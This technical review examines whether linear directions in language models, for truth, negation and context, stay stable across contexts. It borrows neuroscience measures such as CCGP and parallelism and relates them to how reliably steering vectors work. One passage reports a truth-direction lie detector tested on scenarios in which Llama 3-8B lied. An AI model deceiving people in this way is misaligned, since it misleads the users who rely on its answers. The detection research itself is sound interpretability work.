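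Marks pointed out that a probe trained in a single context might fail in another. If every training statement comes from Alice, the exclusive-or of truth and speaker matches the truth label as well as truth itself does, and the probe learns *u* + *z*, where *u* is the part of the truth direction shared by both speakers. If *z* were as long as *u*, the probe would drop to chance on Bob's statements. In practice, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones. Both exclusive-ors were readable, so readability alone did not predict how well a probe would transfer.

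Training a probe on varied data should help it generalize, because interaction components from different contexts then tend to cancel. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) tested this by training probes on more than 40 datasets. Adding different kinds of data significantly improved the probes' performance on new tasks, and adding more examples mattered less.

### Truth and negation

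Negation is the best-studied case of context changing the direction that represents a feature. Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers trained to tell true affirmative statements from false ones could fail on negated statements. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) traced the failure to a two-dimensional subspace of activation space in which true and false statements separate. One direction in it, *t*G, separates true from false whether or not the statement is negated. The other, *t*P, also separates them, but with the opposite sign for negated statements. Bürger and colleagues found this subspace in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma.

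Let *s* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *c* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | *s* | *c* | *sc* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is the capital of Germany. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of Germany. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

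The average activation vectors are then

*h* = *h*₀ + *s* *t*G + *c* *w* + *sc* *t*P,

where *w* is the effect of negation itself. The coding direction for truth is *t*G + *t*P among affirmative statements and *t*G − *t*P among negated ones. This is the form *u* + *cz*, with *t*G as *u* and *t*P as *z*.

The last column of the table is +1 whenever the statement mentions Berlin. The direction *t*P therefore represents whether the statement would be true without the "not", which is a natural thing for a model to compute. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found the same structure in Llama 2-7B with a method that looks for directions along which contrasting statements differ consistently. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether they would be true without the "not", and the third separated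 affirmative statements from negated ones. These correspond to *t*G, *t*P and *w*. The three directions were at right angles, but this isn't evidence about the model because the method always returns directions at right angles.

In a small model, the interaction component (*t*P) can be larger than the general one (*t*G). In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured truth directions separately for affirmative and negated statements in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a cosine of −0.415 between them. If the two directions are equally long, *t*P is about 1.6 times as long as *t*G. Vicidomini scored each direction by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, with 0.5 as chance. The affirmative direction scored 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which it ranked almost perfectly backwards. The general direction scored 0.954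 on the same negated statements. A steering vector built only from affirmative statements would, at the layer measured, push a negated statement towards the model's representation of "false". Vicidomini did not steer the model, so it is unknown whether its answers would change accordingly.

The balance between the two directions also changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. In Llama 3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. At layer 7, *t*P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and *t*G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in later layers *t*G accounted for the larger share.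 Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a stage in the model's processing. The model seems to process the link between Paris and France first and the "not" only later. Whether a truth vector works on negated statements can therefore depend on the layer where an engineer measures or adds it.

Capability also seems to matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same facts, in models ranging from Llama 2-7B to Llama 3.1-70B. The more capable models had more consistent truth directions. The failure under negation may therefore be partly a weakness of smaller models, so Vicidomini's figures may not generalize.

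In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues used the general direction to build a lie detector. They trained it only on simple true and false statements, then tested it on 52 scenarios in which Llama 3-8B produced lies. According to their summary, the detector was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary linear classifier. A toy model suggests why such a direction might form. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Tracking truth helped the model predict the text, and a linear truth code emerged.

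But *t*G is only general across the contexts used to find it. Someone asked Bürger and colleagues whether it might contain an exclusive-or of truth and some feature that never varied in their data, such as whether the text is in French. If so, the direction would turn when the language changed. They replied that it had worked on new topics, new types of statement and the lie scenarios, but that they could not rule this out. Poulis and colleagues later found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" in front of simple factual statements does turn the direction, making the new truth probes nearly perpendicular to the old ones in early and middle layers. Lampinen and colleagues found full reversals during a conversation.

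Language appears to matter much less, at least for negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) took a negation direction from English text and applied it in four languages. Across the models tested, it flipped 48 to 100 per cent of examples when adding negation and 77 to 99 per cent when removing it. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, it flipped at least 88 per cent of the non-English examples, whether adding or removing negation. The experiment concerns *w*, the direction for negation, and not truth, but its evidence comes from interventions in recent models and not only from probes.

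### What carries over from cortex

The formula for *u* and *z* applies to both brains and language models because it assumes only that information is spread over many units and read out linearly. Both systems also have units with thresholds or similar nonlinearities, which can produce an interaction component. Other properties of cortex have no close counterpart in a language model.

Cortical neurons fire different numbers of spikes when the same picture is shown twice, and this noise can hide a weak interaction between features. A language model given the same text computes the same activations, apart from rounding errors, and randomness normally enters only when it picks the next token. A probe can therefore find interactions in a model that would be too weak to detect in a recording from a monkey, so decoding an exclusive-or is weaker evidence of strong mixing in Llama than in prefrontal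 cortex. Johnston and colleagues found that nonlinear mixing protects a code against noisy spiking, but this does not explain why a model would mix features, since its activations don't have that noise. Interference from superposition can act rather like noise, but it is the same each time the model reads the same text.

Neurons in cortex also form loops, exciting and inhibiting one another over hundreds of milliseconds, so a circuit can amplify or cancel an introduced disturbance. A standard language model processes each token through its layers once, in order, so a vector added at layer 13 can't affect layer 12 for that token. It can affect later tokens, which draw on the altered activations and the text they helped produce. The effect of steering can therefore build up over a long answer.

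Wiring in the brain takes up space and energy, and a cortical neuron receives input from only thousands of others, a tiny fraction of the total. A readout that weighs the whole population is therefore an idealization for the brain, but an MLP neuron in a language model can take a weighted sum of every number in the residual stream. The brain's synapses also keep changing throughout life, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so any change in a direction during a conversation comes from the context.

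The method of measurement can distort even a legitimate comparison. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, re-examined four reported parallels between brains and language models, using 17 models from five families. One parallel concerned brain neurons that respond most to a particular number and less to smaller and larger ones. When Wu and colleagues picked the model neurons whose activity correlated best with the size of the number, they found only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily. When they used a criterion that allowed for a peak in the middle, they found neurons with a preferred number in every model, although these were rare among the best-tuned neurons in the Qwen models. Researchers counting nonlinear mixed neurons could make the same error if they first select neurons by their response to one variable alone.

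Wu and colleagues found that steering worked in Qwen3 models of every size, with no significant trend, once they scaled the vector to the norm of the residual stream and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. With a standard procedure, larger models had seemed easier to steer. The norm of the residual stream varies between models, so adding a vector at the same nominal strength is a different intervention in each. Correcting any one of three choices (the units of strength, the measure of success, or the fixed layer and strength) was enough to remove the apparent trend. Comparisons of steering across contexts need similar care, since a vector can seem to fail in a new context only because the activations there have larger norms.

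The results for language also depended on the method. When Wu and colleagues selected neurons by how much they affected the model's predictions, disabling Chinese-selective neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but the opposite effect from disabling English-selective neurons was significant in only five. When they selected neurons by how strongly they fired, the imbalance reversed. The only parallel that held in every model was a linear map of the world, which a probe could use to read the latitude and longitude of cities. That test required no intervention or selection of neurons, so it avoided the choices that had undermined the other parallels, but it can't show that the models use the map.

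Wu and colleagues also compared controlling a model through single neurons with controlling it through population directions. Forcing the neurons most selective for a concept to stay active degraded the text without introducing the concept. But when they added a direction for Paris, a neutral story turned towards the Eiffel Tower and remained fluent.

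## Measuring whether a direction holds across contexts

A probe trained on a mixture of contexts can read a feature well even if the feature's direction changes between contexts. Neuroscientists detect these changes with measures that compare contexts explicitly. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, applied three such measures to recordings from monkeys, and other researchers have since used them on people and language models.

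### CCGP, parallelism and shattering dimensionality

All three measures compare conditions, where a condition is one combination of the variables, such as picture A under rule 1.

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained in some conditions and tested in others. To measure CCGP for the picture, one trains a classifier to tell A from B under rule 1, tests it under rule 2, then swaps the rules and averages the two accuracies. In an ordinary test, the held-out trials come from every condition, so the classifier has already been trained on examples from every context.

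The parallelism score is the average cosine between the coding directions of one variable in different conditions. It is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Bernardi and colleagues try every one-to-one pairing of the conditions on one side with those on the other and report the highest average, so they don't have to assume which conditions belong together. There are two possible pairings for four conditions and 24 for eight.

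Shattering dimensionality measures how many groupings of the conditions a linear classifier can separate. Bernardi and colleagues split the conditions into equal halves in every possible way, train a classifier for each split, and average the accuracies. Four conditions allow three such splits (by picture, by rule, and by the exclusive-or of the two), and eight conditions allow 35.

The next table gives invented activities for three neurons.

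| Neuron | Rule 1, A | Rule 1, B | Rule 2, A | Rule 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

A minus B is (4, 0, 2) under rule 1 and (4, 0, −2) under rule 2. Their dot product is 16 − 4 = 12, and each has a squared length of 20, so their cosine is 12/20 = 0.6. Pairing A under each rule with B under the other rule instead gives the differences (4, 4, 0) and (4, −4, 0), whose cosine is 0. The parallelism score for the picture is the larger of the two cosines, 0.6.

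In the notation for shared directions and interactions, the example has *u* = (2, 0, 0) and *z* = (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. Whenever they are, *u* + *z* and *u* − *z* have the same length, and

cosine = (|*u*|² − |*z*|²) / (|*u*|² + |*z*|²).

The cosine is 0.6 here because *z* is half as long as *u*. It would be 0.88 if *z* were a quarter as long, 0 if the two were equally long, and −0.6 if *z* were twice as long. If *u* and *z* are not perpendicular, the formula changes slightly, but the sign still depends on which is longer.

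The other two measures, CCGP and shattering dimensionality, are as high as they can be in this example. A classifier trained under rule 1 with weights (4, 0, 2) gives A a score of 34 and B a score of 14, so its threshold is 24. Under rule 2 the scores are 30 and 18, and the same threshold still sorts the pictures correctly. A classifier trained under rule 2 also sorts them correctly under rule 1, so CCGP is 100 per cent without noise. Shattering dimensionality is at its maximum because the first neuron separates the pictures, the second separates the rules and the third separates the exclusive-or.

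Steering is a harder test than classification. Adding the steering vector (4, 0, 2) to the activation vector for picture B under rule 2 gives (6, 2, 7), but the activation vector for A under that rule is (6, 2, 3). The steering vector covers only 60 per cent of the distance from B to A along rule 2's coding direction, and it raises the third neuron's activity when it should lower it. A direction with perfect CCGP can therefore still lose considerable steering strength under a different rule.

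The parallelism score can also be high when CCGP is low. Suppose two neurons have the activities (7, 3) for A and (5, 3) for B under rule 1, and (3, 1) for A and (1, 1) for B under rule 2. The coding direction is (2, 0) under both rules, so the parallelism score is 1. But a classifier trained under rule 1 puts its threshold at 6 on the first neuron and then labels everything under rule 2 as B, so CCGP is no better than chance. This happens because changing the rule shifts the activity for both pictures along the direction that the classifier uses. Steering still works, because adding (2, 0) to the activity for B gives exactly the activity for A under either rule. Bernardi and colleagues list other reasons why parallel directions may not yield a high CCGP: noise can tilt the classifier, and the two groups may be much closer together in the test conditions than in the training conditions.

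Parallelism is therefore closer to what an engineer needs to know before steering, but it needs two adjustments. The score ignores the lengths of the coding directions, so the engineer has to compare those separately. The engineer also usually knows which contexts to compare, and should use that pairing because taking the best of 24 pairings inflates the score.

### The monkeys' reversal task

In Bernardi and colleagues' experiment, two monkeys saw one of four abstract pictures on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. A correct action earned a drink for two pictures, and for the other two it only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct action switched for all four pictures, and the reward switched for two. The monkeys usually got the first picture after a change wrong, but then did better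 than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules. They seem to have inferred that the whole context had changed instead of relearning each picture separately.

Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. The team recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal area. For each split, they trained a classifier on three conditions from each group and tested it on the two left out. Three of the splits matched the task variables of context, reward and action. Before a picture appeared, "reward" and "action" referred to the previous trial, and afterwards they referred to the current one.

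| Area | Shattering dimensionality, before picture | CCGP above chance, before picture | Shattering dimensionality, after picture | CCGP above chance, after picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.70 | context, reward | 0.88 | context, reward, action |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 0.75 | context, reward, action | 0.89 | reward, action |
| Anterior cingulate | 0.74 | context, reward, action | 0.88 | reward, action; context very weakly |

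Ordinary classifiers could read nearly all of the 35 groupings in every area, but few groupings besides context, reward and action had a high CCGP. To check whether shared directions alone could explain the results, Bernardi and colleagues simulated a code with no interactions, in which the eight conditions sit at the corners of a box. They adjusted the lengths of the box's sides until the simulated code reproduced the measured CCGP for context, reward and action. In every area, all 100 simulations had a lower shattering dimensionality than the recordings. The real code therefore had interaction components large enough for a classifier to use but too small to destroy the shared directions, which shows that high-dimensional mixing does not rule out a direction that works in every context.

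An accurate probe does not guarantee a direction that holds across conditions. A classifier could read the context with about 90 per cent accuracy from dorsolateral prefrontal neurons after the picture appeared, and from anterior cingulate neurons before it appeared. But CCGP, the accuracy on conditions left out of training, was at chance in the prefrontal case and about 80 per cent in the cingulate case. The prefrontal neurons did have a shared direction for context a second earlier, so the same population can gain or lose one within a trial. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the direction disappears when the neurons combine the context nonlinearly with the picture to choose an action, but they recorded too few neurons to test this.

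CCGP for context was lower when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding of context also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, but these drops were not significant because the estimates were about three times as uncertain. Bernardi and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the geometry matters for behaviour, and not just the presence of the information. The contrast is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because ordinary decoding fell nearly as much as CCGP in the two frontal areas.

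Bernardi and colleagues trained a small artificial network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. In its last hidden layer, classifiers could separate the digits almost perfectly under all 35 ways of splitting them into two equal groups, but only the two splits that the network had to report had a CCGP significantly above chance. This suggests that shared directions form for the distinctions a network is trained to make. If language models behave similarly, a trait that training has rewarded across many topics should be more likely to have a shared direction than one that a classifier can merely detect.

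### The same measures in people

Bernardi and colleagues began recording only after their monkeys had mastered the task, so they could not observe how the geometry formed. Courellis and colleagues (2024) studied people as they learned a similar task, and summarized the work in *The shape of our thoughts*. The 17 participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, so the team could record more than 3,000 neurons in six areas. Each image had a correct response (left or right) and a reward (5 or 25 cents), and both depended on a context that the patients had to work out.

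CCGP was above chance for both the context and the images only in the hippocampus, and only when patients could infer the correct responses after a change of context. This structure appeared whether patients had discovered the rules themselves or the experimenters had explained them, so a few sentences of instruction can be enough to change how a population codes a variable. In the monkey study, shared directions appeared in frontal areas as well as the hippocampus. But the monkeys had far more practice, and the two teams recorded from partly different areas, so it is hard to tell whether the species differ.

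### The same measures in language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) turned the task into text. Four made-up words such as "baf" and "teq" replaced the pictures. The model had to choose "left" or "right" for each word, and a correct choice earned 25 or 5 dollars. A session had up to 320 trials, and every 15 to 32 trials all the correct responses reversed without notice. The prompt contained every earlier trial, with its correct response and outcome. The model's choice was whichever of "left" and "right" had the higher logit.

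The experiment consisted of 30 sessions on each of 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A session counted as showing inference if, after the first error revealed a context switch, the model scored significantly above chance on the next word it had not yet seen in the new context. Only 16.2 per cent of sessions met this criterion. In those sessions, accuracy recovered to about 80 per cent after a single error, compared with over 90 per cent for people who showed inference.

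Zeng and Wang then compared the activation vectors in sessions with and without inference. The figures below are from just before the response and show how well the context code carried over from one word to another.

| Measure for context | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

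The code for the words was almost perfectly parallel across the two contexts in both kinds of session, with scores of 0.954 and 0.966. The two kinds of session differed in the context code, most of all in the later layers, where CCGP rose from 0.814 to 0.916.

A parallelism score of 0.495 is still low. If *u* and *z* are perpendicular, the interaction component is about 58 per cent as long as the shared direction, down from 65 per cent in the sessions without inference. A context vector computed from one word would cover only about half the distance between the contexts for another word, even though a classifier transferred between words is right 85 per cent of the time. High transfer accuracy is therefore not good evidence that steering will work.

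Model size also confounds the comparison. Larger models showed inference more often, and their context codes tended to be more regular. Zeng and Wang's significance test did not control for this, because it shuffled the labels across all sessions instead of within each model. Some of the difference in geometry may therefore reflect model size rather than inference.

Two experiments avoid this problem by comparing the same models before and after training. In the first, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models to predict the responses and outcomes in sessions with other made-up words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent. Averaged over all layers, the parallelism score for context rose from 0.481 to 0.638, and CCGP rose from 0.591 to 0.666. Learning to infer could have made the context directions more parallel, more parallel directions could have improved inference,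 or training could have caused both changes separately.

In the second experiment, Zeng and Wang instead replaced the usual language-modelling objective with one that rewarded only parallel directions. For the context, they computed the difference between the two contexts at each combination of response and outcome, and penalized any angle between these differences. They did the same for the response and the outcome. This raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2 per cent, 2.7 times the original figure. Accuracy on the first test of inference after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The constraint helped most when they applied it to the later layers (a gain of 0.206) and little when they applied it to the early ones (0.048, not significant).

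This is the best evidence so far that parallel directions help a model generalize, but the penalty used the true context and the correct response of every trial. Training therefore gave the models information they would normally have had to infer, and learning to represent it could have improved their answers even without parallel directions. Training another set of models on the same labels, without rewarding parallelism, would separate the two explanations. Still, the experiment shows that developers can change the angle between coding directions. A developer whose steering vector works in only some contexts could try to train the model until the direction is the same in all of them.

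*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) includes a CCGP-like test on the creativity of answers about everyday objects, which is closer to a trait such as honesty than the hidden rule of a word game is. A probe trained to tell high from low creativity in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using some objects, such as a brick, a stapler and a paperclip, was then tested on a new one, such as a bowl. It remained reasonably accurate, but always did worse than a probe trained and tested on the same object. This pattern would fit a shared direction with a moderate interaction component.

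### Predicting which vectors will steer reliably

Braun linked this kind of geometry to steering, which neither Courellis and colleagues nor Zeng and Wang tested. He compared 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour, in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each training pair, he measured the cosine between the pair's difference and the steering vector, which is the mean difference across all pairs. He called the mean of these cosines directional agreement.

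Directional agreement is in effect a parallelism score for single examples. If every difference *d* has length 1 and *m* is their mean, the average cosine between a difference and *m* equals the length of *m*. The average cosine between two differences equals the square of that length. An agreement of 0.5 with the steering vector therefore means an average cosine of 0.25 between the differences of two examples.

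Braun's results imply values of about this size. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, because the parts that pointed in different directions cancelled in the average. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long. If the differences within a dataset are about equally long, which his measurements roughly support, the typical cosine between two examples is about 0.25 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.06 in the least. These numbers are not directly comparable with the scores from monkeys or the word game, because each example also contains differences unrelated to the trait, and a parallelism score removes most of them by averaging within each condition first.

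Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement correlated with larger steering effects and with fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way. Both correlations were statistically significant. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and on half of them in the worst datasets.

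Braun's other predictor was the discriminability index, which measures how well the two groups of training activations separate along the steering direction. It divides the distance between the groups' averages by the typical spread within a group. If the averages are at 1 and −1, a spread of 0.5 gives an index of 4 and almost no overlap, while a spread of 2 gives an index of 1 and a great deal of overlap. This index, too, predicted both the size and the reliability of the effect. In the less steerable datasets, the groups overlapped along the steering direction. A classifier free to choose its own direction could still separate them with little or no overlap, so a probe's accuracy would have been of little use for predicting that steering would fail.

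Another of Braun's experiments is evidence against agreement being the cause of reliability. He built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which began with instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Pairs with instructions agreed much more closely, and for some of these prompts ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. But no kind of prompt produced clearly better steering. An instruction repeated in every pair adds the same difference to all of them, so agreement can rise without the vector representing the behaviour any better.

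The vectors from different prompts had cosines as low as 0.07 with one another and still worked about equally well on average. This is possible if each vector contains a useful part and a large irrelevant one. If two vectors share a useful part of length 1 and have irrelevant parts of length 3 that are perpendicular to it and to each other, their cosine is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, yet both shift a readout along the useful part by the same amount. A low cosine between two contexts' directions is a reason to test whether a vector transfers, but doesn't prove that it won't. The vectors did behave differently on individual questions, and for some kinds of prompt their effects were negatively correlated. Braun concludes that how reliably a vector works depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better prompts can't make vectors reliable for a behaviour with no consistent direction.

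Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and to 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as the slope of the average logit difference between the desired and undesired answers against the vector's strength. They then correlated steerability, across all datasets and layers, with four properties of the training activations. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Alignment is the same as Braun's directional agreement. Manifold capacity is higher if the two groups remain separable when projected onto only a few random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

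| Property of the training activations | Correlation with steerability, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 |

The signal-to-noise ratio still had a correlation of 0.74 with steerability after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset, and also after they controlled for the layer, so the correlation isn't only due to some topics or layers being easier to steer. A correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 accounts for about half to two thirds of the variation in steerability. The ratio can therefore help researchers choose which behaviours and layers to try first, but it can't guarantee that a vector will work.

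The steering vector's length may explain part of the correlation. Differences that agree cancel less, which makes the vector longer, and Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, added the vector at its natural length. A longer vector will usually have a larger effect even if its direction is no better. But length does not explain all of the correlation, since Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the full ratio predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone in most models. Length is also less likely to explain Braun's results on questions that moved the wrong way, because making a vector longer does not normally reverse its effect.

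Bhattarai and Alhanai looked for an explanation in synthetic data, where they knew the feature's true direction. They built activation vectors from many overlapping features, estimated the direction from 400 pairs, and repeated this in 6,000 settings. The estimate's closeness to the true direction had a correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only −0.33 with the number of other active features and practically none with how much the features overlapped. They suggest that averaging recovers the right direction when the groups are well separated. However, the synthetic feature had the same true direction in every example, so its interaction component was zero by design. The simulation therefore covers vectors that fail because the estimate is noisy, but not those that fail because the direction changes across contexts, and collecting more examples helps only with noise. Braun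 found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most of his datasets, which left little estimation noise to remove, yet many of his vectors were still unreliable.

Both studies are correlational, as their authors acknowledge. Braun suggests that agreement and reliability may both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour, but nobody can yet manipulate that representation directly to test this. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions and one method of making vectors, and took their training and test questions from the same datasets. High agreement within a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a direction will hold in contexts the dataset leaves out. In the three-neuron example, a training set drawn entirely from rule 1 would have a directional agreement of exactly 1, but the resulting vector would still lose 40 per cent of its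 effect under rule 2.

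## How context changes the effect of the same signal

CCGP and the parallelism score measure how a population represents a variable, but not how the rest of the network uses it. Two contexts can share a coding direction even if pushing activity along it changes behaviour in only one of them. Neuroscientists found an example in monkeys that answered two different questions about the same moving dots.

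### The motion and colour task

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*) trained two macaques, A and F, to watch a cloud of red and green dots that drifted left or right. A cue on each trial indicated whether the monkey should report the direction most of the dots were moving or the more common colour. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same displays appeared under both cues, so the monkey had to use the motion and ignore the colour on some trials, and do the opposite on others. The team pooled recordings from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field.

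Recordings from monkey A show that the irrelevant signal reached prefrontal cortex without being filtered out first. Strong motion that the monkey had to ignore pushed the population further along the motion axis than medium-strength motion that it had to judge. Yet the ignored motion had almost no influence on the choice, while the judged motion had a large one.

One fixed set of axes for choice, motion and colour described the activity well under both cues. This counts against two other explanations, that the motion axis lines up with the choice axis only when motion matters, or that the choice axis turns towards the motion axis. The good fit also suggests that the interaction component was small, although the signal's influence on behaviour went from large to almost nothing.

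Monkey F's motion signals led to the same conclusions. Its colour signal lay close to the choice axis, and Mante and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out early filtering of that signal.

### The line attractor and the selection vector

To find a mechanism that fits these results, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on a version of the task. Every unit received a motion signal, a colour signal and the cue. The training specified only the correct answer, not how to reach it. The trained network reproduced the main features of the recordings, and the team could then analyse how it worked.

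The network has a line attractor, a line of states in which it can stay when no signal arrives. Its position along the line records the evidence so far, with one choice at each end. A pulse of motion or colour moves the network off the line, and it then settles back, possibly at a different point. If the pulse moves the network by a vector *i*, its final position on the line changes by *s* · *i*, where *s* is called the selection vector.

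A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the first number be the position along the line and the second the distance from it. A motion pulse adds (1, 1) and a colour pulse adds (1, −1), whatever the cue, so both at first move the network one step along the line. Under the motion cue the selection vector is (1, 1), and the network settles along a path at right angles to it:

- After a motion pulse, it slides from (1, 1) to (2, 0). The settling has doubled the first step, and *s* · *i* = 2.
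- After a colour pulse, it slides from (1, −1) to (0, 0). The settling has undone the first step, and *s* · *i* = 0.

Under the colour cue, the selection vector is (1, −1), and the results swap. The motion pulse still moves the network to (1, 1), but the network then returns to (0, 0). Over a whole trial, only the relevant pulses add up.

The cue can change the selection vector without changing any connection because the units respond nonlinearly. The cue moves the network to another region of activity space, where the same connections produce different local behaviour. The monkeys' neural activity also occupied separate regions under the two cues.

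The network's motion and colour signals lasted as long as the dots did, but in the recordings from the monkeys they faded earlier. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) reanalysed the recordings with a method that allows several dimensions per variable, and found that the information was still present but had rotated into dimensions that a single fixed axis did not capture.

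### Two mechanisms that fit equally well

A mechanism other than a change in the selection vector also fits these recordings. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of linear model directly to the recordings. In one, the cue changed the recurrent dynamics but not the motion and colour inputs, as in the trained network, while in the other it changed only the inputs. The two were about equally accurate on conditions left out of the fit, and both did much better than a model in which only the starting state depended on the cue.

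The second model needed only modest changes. When motion was irrelevant, its input was on average 38 per cent weaker, and its direction differed by 33 degrees between the cues. For colour the figures were 22 per cent and 25 degrees. Together, these changes in strength and direction were enough to account for the selection. The angles correspond to cosines of 0.84 and 0.91, which would look like a stable code on a parallelism score. Plots of the activity along fixed axes also looked much the same for both models, so the stable axes that Mante and colleagues saw don't rule out changes of this size.

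Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, put both mechanisms into one equation. If a pulse's effect is *s* · *i* in each context, the difference between two contexts is

Δ(*s* · *i*) = *s̄* · Δ*i* + Δ*s* · *ī*,

where Δ marks the difference between the contexts and a bar marks the average over them. The first term comes from a change in the input, and the second from a change in how the network processes it. Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a train of sounds. The rats all performed well, but they differed substantially in how much they relied on each mechanism. Artificial networks trained in the usual way covered only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with the data, so a single trained network is a poor guide to what every brain does.

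A network's connectivity limits which mechanism it can use. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* reports that *rank-one* networks, whose units influence one another through a single shared pattern, can change only their inputs. Changing the selection vector requires more dimensions of connectivity.

### The gradient argument

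If an engineer adds the same steering vector in every context, the input is constant and Δ*i* in Pagan and colleagues' equation is zero. Any difference in the vector's effect between contexts must then come from the second term, the change in later processing.

In a language model, the gradient plays the part of the selection vector. Let *f*(*h*) be an output of interest, such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", as a function of the activation vector *h* at the steered layer. The gradient ∇*f*(*h*) lists how fast the output changes as each number in *h* increases. For a small strength α,

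*f*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *f*(*h*) + α *v* · ∇*f*(*h*).

The function *f* includes all the later layers and their inputs from the rest of the conversation, so its gradient can differ between contexts.

Steering shifts a fixed linear readout equally in every context, because the readout's gradient is always its weights. This holds however nonlinearly the model mixes its features before that point. In the three-neuron code, the coding direction for the picture is (4, 0, 2) under rule 1 and (4, 0, −2) under rule 2. Adding (4, 0, 2) raises a readout with fixed weights (4, 0, 2) by 20 under both rules. The effect drops to 12 under rule 2, the 40 per cent loss worked out earlier, only if the readout's weights also change to (4, 0, −2). Finding mixed selectivity in a language model therefore does not show that global steering will fail, because it can fail this way only if the later computation also depends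 on context.

The effect of steering can also reverse when the code has no interaction component. Suppose the activation vector is (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the feature and *c* is 5 in one context and −5 in the other. In the next layer, one neuron receives *x* + *c* and another receives *x* − *c*. Each neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network's output is the first neuron's activity minus the second's. The table shows what happens at *x* = 2 when steering adds the vector (1, 0).

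| | Context 1 (*c* = 5) | Context 2 (*c* = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 7 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| Second neuron | 0 → 0 | 7 → 8 |
| Output | 7 → 8 | −7 → −8 |
| Effect of steering | +1 | −1 |

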